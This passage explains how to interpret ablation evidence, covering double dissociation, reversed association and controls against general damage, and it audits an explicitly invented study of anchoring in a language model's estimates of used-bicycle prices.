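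A double dissociation adds a second intervention with the opposite pattern, which rules out the explanation that one task is simply more sensitive to everything. Many neuropsychologists have taken it as strong evidence for separate systems. In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed that a single process can still produce it. Suppose two tasks both depend on the amount of computation a model does:

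| Amount of computation | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 70% |

Starting from the medium level, reducing computation harms only the easy task and increasing it helps only the hard task, which is a double dissociation even though only one underlying quantity changes.

A single quantity can explain even opposite effects, such as the finding that a chain of thought improves maths and harms the learning of artificial grammars. Longer text before the answer might help one task and hurt the other. Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. Suppose maths and grammar scores are 40% and 80% in one condition, 60% and 60% in a second, and 70% and 75% in a third. Maths rises and grammar falls from the first condition to the second, but both rise from the second to the third. No single quantity can produce this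 pattern if more of it always moves a given task's score in the same direction. A reversed association shows only that at least two quantities matter, and these need not be two reasoning systems.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point with a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the processor of an early games console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these does a small part of a general operation such as addition, and the games differ in which operations they need at which moments, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Attention heads that affect only maths or only anchoring could also be doing part of a general operation. The analogy is limited because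 engineers designed the chip around general operations, whereas training might well produce more specialised parts. But researchers couldn't tell from lesion results alone which kind of system they were studying.

### Separating specific effects from damage

Ablation is still useful, because researchers can test the alternative explanations. The most common one is general damage, and the basic control for it is to ablate random components that match the selected ones in number, layer and size of output. In the study by Dura and colleagues, 70% of the selected heads were in the middle third of the network, so heads drawn at random from all layers are not a close match. Using many random sets also helps, since a single set may happen to include an unusually important head.

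Researchers can also vary the strength of the intervention, for instance by replacing a quarter, half or all of a component's output. If the component carries the stock number's influence, anchoring should shrink as more of the output is replaced, while the model continues to price good bicycles above bad ones. If the intervention only does damage, the anchoring and the price gap will probably collapse together. But an uneven curve doesn't prove damage, because later layers may compensate for a small replacement but not a large one.

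A stronger test is to amplify the component instead, which should increase anchoring without changing how much the bicycle's condition matters. Damage to the model would seldom produce that combination.

Agreement between methods is persuasive only if the methods have different weaknesses. Forcing an immediate answer and setting activations to zero can both put a model in unfamiliar conditions, so they might give the same result for that reason alone. Resample ablation and rewording the prompt have less in common, so the same result from both would be stronger evidence.

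### Auditing an invented study

Suppose a team asks a hybrid model to estimate the prices of 40 used bicycles from their descriptions. They vary the irrelevant stock number and the bicycle's condition, which should affect the price. With thinking off, the model always answers with just a price. The high stock number raises the average estimate by 70 euros with thinking off and by 60 euros with thinking on. The team then zeroes the outputs of 12 attention heads that attend to the stock number, and the shift with thinking off falls to 14 euros.

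They claim that anchoring comes from an automatic heuristic, that the 12 heads account for 80% of it, that it works the same way when the model reasons in writing, and that it is built into the architecture. A reviewer asks for more conditions, and the full results are:

| Thinking | Intervention | Shift from stock number | Difference between good and poor condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | €70 | €200 |
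| Off | Recite a sonnet before answering | €45 | €190 |
| Off | Zero ablation of the 12 heads | €14 | €60 |
| Off | Resample ablation of the 12 heads | €35 | €195 |
| Off | Resample ablation of matched random heads | €63 | €195 |
| On | None | €60 | €210 |
| On | Resample ablation of the 12 heads | €48 | €205 |
| On | Resample ablation of matched random heads | €58 | €205 |

The 80% reduction in the stock number's effect under zero ablation is misleading, because zero ablation also reduced the effect of the bicycle's condition by 70%. The model had mostly stopped responding to the description. Resample ablation left the effect of condition almost unchanged and lowered the shift from the stock number to 35 euros, compared with 63 for matched random heads. The effect specific to the 12 heads is therefore 28 euros, or 40% of the original shift. Suppose the 95% interval for this effect across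 bicycles runs from 12 to 44 euros, which excludes zero.

With thinking on, the same comparison gives only 10 euros, with an interval from −3 to 23. The team therefore hasn't shown whether these heads matter when the model reasons. The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects of more than a third of the shift, and later layers may have compensated for part of the loss.

The sonnet result is also a problem for the claim that anchoring works the same way in both modes. Irrelevant text alone reduced the shift from 70 euros to 45. If 45 euros is a fair estimate of the number's direct effect on an answer that follows a chain of thought, the written reasoning added 15 euros of anchoring, whereas the original comparison suggested that it removed 10. This calculation assumes that the total shift is the sum of the number's direct effect and the effect of the written reasoning, which the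 team hasn't tested.

The word "heuristic" is also too strong, because the prices depend heavily on the bicycle's condition, as they would in a proper valuation. The claim about architecture has no support, because the team tested one model and never varied its design.

The data support the narrower conclusion that, in this model, an irrelevant stock number raises price estimates for bicycles like these even when the model writes no reasoning. With thinking off, replacing the information in the 12 heads reduces the 70-euro effect by about 28 euros more than matched random replacements do.
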